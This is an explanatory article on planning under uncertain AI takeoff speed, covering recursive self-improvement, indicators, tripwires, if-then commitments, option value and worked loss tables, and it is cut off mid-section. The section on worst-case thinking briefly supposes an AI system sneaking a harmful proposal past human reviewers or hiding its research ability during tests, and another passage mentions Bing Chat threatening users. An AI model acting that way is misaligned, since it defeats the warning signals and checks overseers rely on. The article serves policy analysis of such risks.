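# Hedging against uncertain AI takeoff speed: early-warning indicators, if-then commitments and the option to pause

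## Why AI plans depend on takeoff speed, and what hedging means

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Guesses range from weeks to decades. Nobody knows which is right, but AI developers, governments and the foundations that fund safety work have to plan now, and a plan that suits a ten-year takeoff can be useless in a ten-week one. One option is to hedge, which means choosing a plan that gives up some benefit in the expected case in order to work tolerably in several cases. Hedging against uncertain takeoff speed usually means watching chosen measurements for signs of acceleration, committing in advance to act when they reach a set level, and keeping it possible to slow, pause or shut down AI development.

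The idea of a takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could also outdo people at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition, with each system creating a successor that is better at AI research as well as at everything else. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the speed of this process a central question. *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, Pacific Standard's review of the book, says that superintelligence might emerge slowly enough for people to realize what is happening or too quickly for that, which is the contrast that matters most for planning.

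### What takeoff means

Bostrom's classic definition measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI systems matched good human scientists in 2030, and by 2033 no scientist could follow what they were doing, the takeoff would have lasted three years. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. Takeoffs lasting months or years fall in between.

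Other researchers measure takeoff differently. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy focuses on the period between AI that falls short of human level but already has a huge impact and AI that matches people, because Davidson thinks there is more disagreement about that period. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. In the version given in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. World output now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring very rapid change.

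These measures can give different results for the same events. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which the laboratory runs at the speed of its computers while clinical trials, elections and markets continue at their own pace. That could be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure and a slow one by Christiano's.

Takeoff speed is also separate from continuity. A discontinuous takeoff includes a jump that breaks from earlier trends. For example, a developer's models might improve in small steps for years until the next one outperforms every human expert. According to an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, a fast takeoff can follow a predictable curve, and a slow one can contain a surprise breakthrough. Planners have to consider both properties because speed determines how much time they have to respond, and continuity determines whether last year's measurements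 are a useful guide to next year.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Much of the argument about takeoff speed depends on whether AI systems can automate AI research, meaning the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. At Anthropic, for example, an engineer asked Claude to investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

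Automation comes in degrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an early coding tool does perhaps 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, later systems do 5 or 50 percent, and an AI that can do anything a person can do does all of it. If AI did its share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would run 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast: 1.01 times at 1 percent, twice at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. The last few percent therefore add far more speed than the first fifty. Real projects speed up less than this, because experiments still take computing time and bottlenecks move to other steps. Anthropic, for example, found that once Claude was producing much more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

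Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system speeds up the making of a more capable successor. For example, a model might discover a cheaper way to train models, which helps produce a stronger model that discovers an even cheaper way. People use the term differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Ord applies it to every version of the loop, including those where people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for the complete version, in which AI develops its successor without human help, as does the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The loop began years ago by Ord's definition, with such things as a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, but it has not happened yet by Anthropic's. The broad sense is more useful for planning because a loop can shorten everyone's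 timetable long before people stop taking part in it. Whether it could also produce a sudden jump is a separate dispute.

By August 2026, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a more modest result. When models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen, the best achieved at most 15 percent of that technique's gain. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI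 development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At the end of that month, AISI noted that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How the best plan changes with the speed

Developers have long fixed jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, after release, when users find them. In a takeoff that lasts years, this works fairly well because each system is still weak enough to patch and engineers learn from every fault. The CeSIA textbook warns that in a fast takeoff, a developer might have to fix every jailbreak before release, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a later fix was ready.

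The usefulness of a new law also depends on takeoff speed. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass an act requiring outside tests of AI systems, and the testing agency needs another year to hire and train its staff. If a takeoff begins the day the bill is introduced and lasts eight years, the agency has five years to test real systems, find out which tests work, and learn from accidents while they are still survivable. If the takeoff lasts eight weeks, it ends while the bill is still in committee.

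Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments have to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Ord identifies another problem with speed, which no amount of funding can fix. Larger jumps in ability from one model to the next remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

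In a takeoff of weeks, the defences that count are those that exist on the first day, such as a monitoring system already running on a company's internal AI agents, a rehearsed emergency plan, or an official who already has the authority to stop a training run. A fast takeoff weakens some defences less than others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity, where AI can accelerate both. Biology is harder, because an engineered virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. A vaccine factory therefore helps only if it is already built when the takeoff starts.

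### Three ways to plan

A planner can bet on a gradual takeoff by releasing systems step by step, letting outside testers find the problems, and writing rules once it is clear what they need to cover. This avoids precautions against dangers that never arrive, and people get the medical and economic benefits of AI sooner. But if the takeoff lasts weeks, the planner's institutions will be only half built when it happens.

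A planner can also bet on a fast takeoff and assume that no useful warning will come. That means imposing strict limits now, before the evidence is in, and funding only safety work that will be ready within months. Ord mentions that such limits could include caps on how much capability may rise per month and bans on certain approaches to recursive self-improvement. Some people who follow the field closely feel this urgency. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's November findings as suggesting that, on a naive extrapolation, the full version of the loop is possibly less than a year away, but also lists ways this could prove wrong. If the takeoff then lasts twenty years, the planner will have delayed useful technology, neglected the slow work of building competent institutions, and probably used up the credibility needed for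 a second warning.

The remaining way is to hedge. A hedger takes steps now that there would be no time for in a fast takeoff, prefers those that would be useful or impose little burden in a slow one, and delays more burdensome measures until there is evidence for them. A plan built for a middling takeoff of two years is not a hedge, because it still bets on one speed and can fail if takeoff is faster or slower.

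The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a hedge of this kind. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much less certainty about how far automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. So IFP recommended preparing to slow certain activities without slowing them yet. Policymakers would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer. Meanwhile, the government would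 pay for things worth having anyway, such as stronger cybersecurity and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would write guidelines for managing rapid capability growth. If takeoff is slow or never comes, the country will have paid for somewhat more testing capacity than it needed.

Waiting for more evidence may not settle the question of takeoff speed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, notes that experts who expect acceleration and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may leave both camps roughly where they were. It adds that the most extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. Hedging also depends on evidence and so has the same problem, but it can at least make people state in advance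 which data would change what they do.

### The parts of a hedge

A hedge against takeoff speed has four working parts: indicators, tripwires, if-then commitments and options kept open.

An indicator is a quantity that people track because it gives evidence about takeoff, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help. A leading indicator moves before the change that matters, and a lagging one moves after it. Public test scores can lag badly. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton relay a warning from Ajeya Cotra of METR that companies typically announce scores when they release a model, and could have far stronger models in private. Indicators can also become less useful over time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to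 measure even as they improve.

A tripwire is a level of AI capability or acceleration, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. An if-then commitment specifies that response. If AI reaches the tripwire, whoever made the commitment must have certain protections in place or stop. Options are the practical means of keeping the commitment, above all the ability to slow down or pause. Pausing means temporarily stopping the training or deployment of more capable systems. Keeping these options available until more is known is valuable even if nobody ever uses them, and this value is called option value.

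A hedge needs an indicator, a tripwire, a promise to stop and a workable way of stopping, and each is close to useless without the others. A company with a tripwire and no indicator cannot tell when its models have reached the tripwire. With an indicator and no tripwire, it will have to argue about whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. If it has both but has promised nothing, crossing the tripwire doesn't commit it to any action. And a promise to stop means little from a company that has no workable way of stopping. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the means of checking on one another do not yet exist. It could pause alone at once, but thinks this would accomplish much less. Anthropic adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, so the option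 to pause also needs a tripwire, and the adjudicator needs an indicator.

Every response has a lead time, from the first signal to the protection being in place, and the tripwire has to be set low enough that the protection is ready before the danger begins. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months. Suppose a company believes the danger begins when AI can carry out a month-long research project alone, about 160 working hours, and that the right protection takes a year to build. At that rate, task length doubles three times in a year, an eightfold increase, so the tripwire should be set at 20 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, task length doubles six times in a year, a 64-fold increase, and the tripwire should be set at two and a half hours. Anthropic's models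 were well past that by the spring of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. The company can then keep its hedge only by shortening the lead time, which means building most of the protection before any signal arrives. In a discontinuous takeoff, even a well-placed tripwire may give no warning, because a single new model can go from under 20 hours to far beyond 160.

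## Deciding whether to hedge or to bet on one speed

Hedging takes effort even when it works, because someone has to run the measurements, rehearse the emergency plan and deal with false alarms. A planner who was sure of the takeoff speed could skip this work and prepare only for that speed. Whether to hedge therefore depends on how much better the planner would do with evidence that arrives later, and on whether the planner could still act on it. Economists and decision theorists have studied both questions since the 1960s, mostly for decisions about factories and wilderness.

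### What evidence and open options are worth

The value of information is how much a decision's expected outcome improves if a piece of evidence arrives first. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with introducing the idea in 1966 and illustrates it with an umbrella. There is a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $30, buying one is the better choice. With a perfect forecast, though, the owner would buy one only if rain was coming, at an expected cost of $3, so the forecast is worth up to $27. If umbrellas cost $1, the forecast would be worth at most 90 cents, because the owner might as well buy one regardless. Similarly, nobody needs to know the takeoff speed before paying for a very cheap precaution.

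Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, entered environmental economics with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and with work by Claude Henry in the same year. Their problem was whether to develop a piece of wild land now or leave it for the time being. Development is permanent, while a decision to wait is not, and the planner will know more about the benefits of each by the time the second chance comes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as

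E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect by choosing after the news arrives, and the second is what the planner can expect by choosing before. Suppose preservation is worth 50 for certain, and development will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. A planner who chooses now can expect 50 either way. One who waits gets 100 half the time and 50 the other half, which averages 75, so the option is worth 25. It can never be worth less than zero, since the planner is free to ignore the news.

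Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher proved that the two are mathematically equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $386 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year of sales and half the time builds nothing. The option to wait is worth the difference, $86.

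Waiting can also be a mistake. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm in Pindyck's example should build at once, because the sales it would lose by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should be made only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Waiting is most valuable when a step is hard to undo and useful information is coming.

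Option value is a reason to delay whichever step is hardest to reverse, and sometimes that is the safety measure. A company can still publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after a three-month delay, but it cannot recall them once they are out. Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that some spending goes on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, a government that builds a large inspectorate for a takeoff that never comes will not get all its money back, and a company that pauses research for two years may lose its best staff to rivals.

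### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. The original argument assumed such learning would occur. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this assumption "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that in a simple choice between developing and not developing, the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the whole decision, so keeping the option open is worth nothing if no information is coming.

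For some kinds of harm, waiting may teach very little. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies a regulator who can learn whether AI is harmful only if people use it. As an invented example, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 a year, does damage of 3 a year if it is harmful, and has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first year. If people learn during that year whether the system is harmful, and can stop using it if it is, the second year brings an average gain of 0.6, which makes adoption worthwhile. If they cannot stop, the second year brings another average loss of 0.2, and not adopting the system would have been better.

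Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman conclude more cautiously in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that adoption should be gradual, because they assume that society learns about the risks over time. If the potential damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, they find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

Gans is mainly concerned with survivable harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, where a society can try something and stop if it regrets it. A society can't do that with a fast takeoff. But Gans's distinction still matters for hedging, because evidence about takeoff speed comes in both ways. A government that does nothing will learn something each time a company releases a model, but it won't learn how much AI is speeding up research inside that company unless somebody measures it. An industry-wide pause would give people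 time to build protections but produce little new evidence about speed, since most of that evidence comes from building more capable systems.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI when they can deploy it throughout the business now, wait for better AI, or pay for a small pilot. Waiting keeps a firm flexible but teaches it nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot is worth paying for only if it improves what the firm can do when it commits. Hedging against uncertain takeoff speed is more like running a pilot than waiting, because the hedger pays for measurements and preparations that make it possible to change plans later.

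### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose takeoff has a 70 percent chance of being slow and a 30 percent chance of being fast. A government can prepare for a slow takeoff by writing rules gradually as problems appear. If takeoff is slow, the loss is 10, from accidents that happen before the rules catch up. If takeoff is fast, the rules are only half written and the loss is 100. Or the government can prepare for a fast takeoff by imposing strict limits now. The loss is then 40 either way, because the limits protect people but also delay a lot of useful technology.

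The expected loss from preparing for a slow takeoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, and from preparing for a fast one it is 40, so a government that had to bet on one speed would bet on slow. If it could learn the speed in advance, it would prepare for that speed, and its expected loss would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. Knowing the speed would therefore be worth 37 − 19 = 18, almost half the expected loss from betting on slow.

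Nobody can tell the government the speed in advance, but it can watch for a signal. Suppose it starts with the slow plan, pays 3 for measurements and a standby plan, and switches to strict limits if the signal appears. It can then end up in any of these positions:

| Plan | Loss in a slow takeoff | Loss in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for slow | 10 | 100 |
| Prepare for fast | 40 | 40 |
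| Hedge | 13, or 43 after a false alarm | 53 with a timely signal, or 103 if the signal is missed |

The 53 includes a penalty of 10 for switching after takeoff has begun, because limits imposed in a hurry work less well than limits already in place.

Let *q* be the chance of a timely signal if the takeoff is fast, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it is slow. The hedge's average loss is 13 + 30*f* in a slow takeoff and 103 − 50*q* in a fast one. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected loss of

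40 − 15*q* + 21*f*

With a good signal, say *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the expected loss is 30.1, compared with 37 from betting on slow. With a poor signal, say *q* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, the expected loss is 37.6, so the government would do slightly better to bet on slow and save the cost of the measurements.

The break-even point between these cases depends on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 10 percent, the hedge beats the slow bet if the signal catches more than 34 percent of fast takeoffs. At 50 percent, the signal has to catch more than 90 percent. Above 57 percent, the hedge does worse than the slow bet even if the signal catches every fast takeoff. False alarms matter this much because they happen only in slow takeoffs, which are more likely than fast ones in the example.

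A perfect signal would reduce the expected loss to 25. Before subtracting the cost of the hedge, that is 15 better than the slow bet, while knowing the speed in advance would be 18 better. The difference of 3 comes from finding out late, which adds a penalty of 10 in the 30 percent of cases where the takeoff is fast. Real signals are imperfect, and in a very fast takeoff the signal may arrive too late to use.

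### Planning for the worst

Calculating expected losses requires probabilities, which some planners would rather not use. One alternative is worst-case planning, which means choosing the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the planner's loss and the smallest loss they could have had with hindsight. In a slow takeoff, the best bet leads to a loss of 10, so a government that prepared for a fast one and lost 40 has a regret of 30. In a fast takeoff, the best bet leads to a loss of 40, so a government that prepared for a slow one and lost 100 has a regret of 60.

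| Plan | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for slow | 37 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare for fast | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Hedge, good signal (*q* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | 30.1 | 103 | 63 |
| Hedge, poor signal (*q* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1) | 37.6 | 103 | 63 |
| Hedge, perfect signal | 25 | 53 | 13 |

As long as the signal can fail, a government that wants to minimize either its maximum regret or its worst loss will prepare for a fast takeoff. If the signal is perfect, hedging has the smallest maximum regret, at 13, but preparing for a fast takeoff still has the smallest worst loss, at 40 compared with 53 for hedging.

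The table also shows what is wrong with applying these rules so strictly. The good signal and the poor one get the same score in the last two columns, and so would a signal that missed one fast takeoff in a million. A less extreme approach is to average over the signal's successes and failures and be pessimistic only about the speed. With the good signal, the hedge's average loss is then 16 in a slow takeoff and 63 in a fast one, so its regrets are 6 and 23, both below the regret of 30 from preparing for fast. At the same false-alarm rate, the hedge keeps this advantage as long as the signal catches more than 66 percent of fast takeoffs.

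Whether such averaging is reasonable depends on why the signal might fail. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. One good reason is that something is working against you. If ten smart people check the proposals of an AI system that wants to get a harmful one past them, it does not help that most possible proposals are harmless, because the system will look for the one they miss. Nobody is choosing the takeoff speed to defeat the plan, so it makes sense to assign probabilities to it. But an AI system could make the signal fail on purpose by concealing its research ability during tests, and a government that thought this likely should not rely on an average from earlier, more honest systems.

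Cryptographers have a different reason for pessimism. They assume that someone is reading every message, although this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Some preparations for a fast takeoff similarly work in a slow one. For example, a laboratory that can shut down its AI agents within minutes can also do it over a week. But a strict limit on research still holds back research if the takeoff turns out to be slow, which is why the example assigns a loss of 40 to preparing for a fast takeoff even when that was unnecessary.

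### Spreading effort too thin

Some people object that a planner who tries to prepare for every takeoff speed will be prepared for none. This can happen. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, and a monitoring system for a fast takeoff and inspector training for a slow one would cost $8 million each. If it gives $5 million to each, it will end up with an incomplete monitoring system and too few trained inspectors. It would do better to bet on either speed and fund that project in full.

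The hedge in the worked example avoids this because the government follows the slow plan and pays a little extra to be able to change it, rather than splitting the budget in half. This works when the switch is cheap to prepare, which is not the case for something like a vaccine factory.

A large group can also hedge even if each of its members bets on one speed. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord treats the response to this uncertainty as a portfolio to which many people contribute. One researcher can work on emergency shutdown while another starts a ten-year training programme, and neither has to do half of each. The foundation in the example could pay for the monitoring system and leave the inspectors to somebody else, but it would need to check that somebody else is covering them, because people who read the same forecasts can easily all bet on the same speed, even when they decide separately.

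Professionals who work on making AI go well often expect it to transform the world soon, and Ord worries that they may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and started betting on it. Ord's own estimate is an even chance of transformation by 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. On that estimate, a book that takes five years to have any effect has about a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. By contrast, Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society give early dates more attention than they do now.

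### Where effort makes the most difference

A stronger argument for betting is that a planner should concentrate on the scenarios where work has more effect. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* illustrates this by supposing that the chance of avoiding disaster rises with safety work along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Extra work then has the most effect when the odds are even. The effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of disaster. This product is 0.25 at 50 percent but only about 0.01 at 1 percent or 99 percent, so a researcher would be about 25 times as useful at even odds as at either extreme.

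If a slow takeoff has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and a fast one a 50 percent chance, extra work does nearly three times as much good in the fast one. Multiplying by the probabilities in the worked example gives 0.063 for slow and 0.075 for fast, so a researcher should lean slightly towards fast even though slow is more likely. But the argument does not always favour the more dangerous scenario. If disaster is 99 percent certain in a fast takeoff, the figure for fast falls to 0.003, and the researcher should work on the slow one. One commenter adds that a neglected scenario with worse odds may be a better place to work than a crowded one.

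People who make this argument about AI usually compare early and late dates rather than fast and slow takeoffs. Timing and speed are separate questions, but Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to expect early dates to go with fast takeoffs. The quickest feedback loop, in which AI improves software, is likely to be automated before the slower ones that involve designing and manufacturing chips. And if each improvement in AI is harder to make, reaching human level and going beyond it will both take longer.

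Forethought, a research group, defines leverage as the expected impact of an effort if a given scenario comes true. It has made rough estimates of leverage for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought agrees with the usual case for concentrating on 2027, which is that few people are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is greater, but it also sees reasons to favour a later date. One is that money and staff would have time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and nine years of such growth would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. Another is that people would understand the problem better.

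Forethought also estimates that a future in which people avoid a takeover is 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because the early date carries a greater risk that a few people seize extreme power. So someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage that, and should concentrate on the early date. Funders probably cannot, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. For work on improving the future rather than preventing takeover, Forethought favours concentrating on dates more than ten years away.

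One reply to *Broad Timelines* defends the early focus on other grounds. The commenter gives a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and expects that preparing for an early date will still be useful if automation comes late, while preparing for a late date will help less if it comes early. This seems right for a security team or a set of tests, because these will still be there in 2035. It seems less right for a strategy built around the current president and leading companies, because both may have changed by then.

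Even if all of this is correct, leverage is not a reason to abandon the hedge in the worked example, because the table of losses already accounts for it. Compared with preparing for slow, preparing for fast reduces the loss by 60 in a fast takeoff and increases it by 30 in a slow one, so the choice matters twice as much when the takeoff is fast. Weighted by the probabilities, these become a reduction of 18 and an increase of 21, so the bet on fast is 3 worse than the bet on slow. Giving fast takeoffs extra weight because effort matters more there would count leverage twice.

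### Working with made-up probabilities

The 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff in the example is made up, and many people think any such figure would be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, say that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against.

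People who refuse to guess the odds of a fast takeoff have a point, but the government still has to choose a plan. If it chooses the slow plan over the fast one because it refuses to guess, it is acting as if the chance of a fast takeoff were below one in three, the point at which the two plans are equally good. Ord compares such a government to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

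The hedger also does not need a very precise probability. With the good signal from the worked example, the hedge has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a fast takeoff is anywhere between 14 and 51 percent, so two officials who put it at 15 and 50 percent should still choose the same plan. With the poor signal, the hedge does not beat both bets at any probability. The officials would therefore do better to argue about how reliable the signal is than about how likely a fast takeoff is. They can also test at least part of the signal's reliability beforehand, which they cannot do with takeoff speed.

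The size of the losses matters more. Suppose an unprepared society loses 1,000 in a fast takeoff instead of 100, because the result could include human extinction. If everything else stays the same, the expected loss is 307 for the bet on slow, about 84 for the hedge with the good signal, and still 40 for preparing for fast, which is now easily the best plan. The hedge could compete only if its signal caught more than 95 percent of fast takeoffs. This is probably the best argument against hedging, and people who expect a fast takeoff to be deadly have good reason to want strict limits now. Those limits might not work. If they failed in one in ten fast takeoffs and the loss was then 1,000, the expected loss from preparing for fast would rise to about 69. But this hardly helps the case for hedging, because the hedger would switch to the same unreliable limits, and the signal would still have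 to catch about 95 percent of fast takeoffs.

### Waiting for evidence or paying to produce it

Governments face the same choice when they decide how much evidence they need before regulating AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. A group of seventeen researchers wrote that the risks used to justify highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

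Option value partly supports this position. A strict rule can be hard to reverse, so if better evidence is coming, it may be better to wait for it. False alarms also increase the expected loss. In the worked example, a government that caught 80 percent of fast takeoffs but also reacted to half of all slow ones would have an expected loss of 38.5, which is higher than if it ignored the signal.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that better evidence will come by itself. They note that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since the documents can turn up in court. A good record can also mislead people, as the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful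 missions before the launch that destroyed it. If Casper and colleagues are right, a government gains much less by waiting for evidence than the theory of option value suggests, because that theory assumes that the planner learns while waiting.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection, and documents explaining how a developer would shut down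 its systems. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, none of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

These rules also burden developers, who have to fill in forms and pay assessors, and some fear that the information will be used to justify stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. The second reply is persuasive up to a point, but more information can also lead a regulator to raise more false alarms. If reporting rules improved the signal in the worked example from poor to good without adding false alarms, the government's lowest expected loss would fall from 37 to 30.1. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 6.9 for the rules, on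 top of the 3 it already pays for the hedge. But the rules might be worth nothing if they mainly produced alarming reports that nobody could interpret.

By 2025 the two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggested, since many supporters of evidence-based policy also wanted more testing before release and more disclosure by companies. They still disagree about what to do while the evidence is thin. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that for the worst risks the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. It recommends if-then commitments as a way around the dispute. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who expects them never can agree on what should happen if they appear. If they never do, the commitment requires little beyond the tests.

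A government that plans to act on a warning signal needs the legal powers to do so before the signal arrives. Transformer warns that if a legislature starts work only when AI reaches a tripwire, passing a law might take another 24 months. In a fast takeoff, a government that had excellent measurements but no law in place would be no better off than one that had missed the signal. Ord expects that a government that waits until the timing is clear will have only its bluntest measures left.

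## Drawing up a plan that changes with the evidence

The government in the worked example starts with one plan and switches to another if a signal appears. A real planner also has to decide which signal to watch, how early to switch, and which later choices the first plan must leave open. Planners often face what they call deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are, or sometimes on how good or bad they would be. Military and flood planners have developed methods for this situation that do not depend on a forecast.

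### Finding the assumptions that could fail

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning mainly to help the US Army plan years ahead, according to its *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* divides the method into five steps. The planner first lists the assumptions behind the present plan, including those so familiar that nobody mentions them. The planner then picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (a plausible event could make them fail). For each of these, the planner chooses a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is weakening. The last two steps are to find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

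Suppose an army plans to land its supplies at an ally's only deep-water port. The plan depends on the ally's permission, and an election could end that permission. The signpost might be the opposition's lead in the polls. Signing a treaty before the election would be a shaping action, and surveying a port in another country would be a hedging action.

Listing assumptions can show people that they are preparing for the wrong problem. Maven's Notebook's *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* describes an Australian water utility that expected its main problem to be a growing volume of sewage sludge. When the staff talked through their plans, they realised that regulation mattered more than volume, because the utility needed permission to keep spreading sludge on land, and concern about chemical contamination could end that permission.

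### Working out when to switch

Assumption-based planning shows where a plan is weak. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, adds a map of what to do next and when. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, trace the idea to the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios had forced officials to revise regulations and existing plans. Dutch planners wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. They asked how high the sea could rise before the present defences stopped working, rather than how high it would be in a given year. That height is the same whether the sea reaches it in 2060 or 2100.

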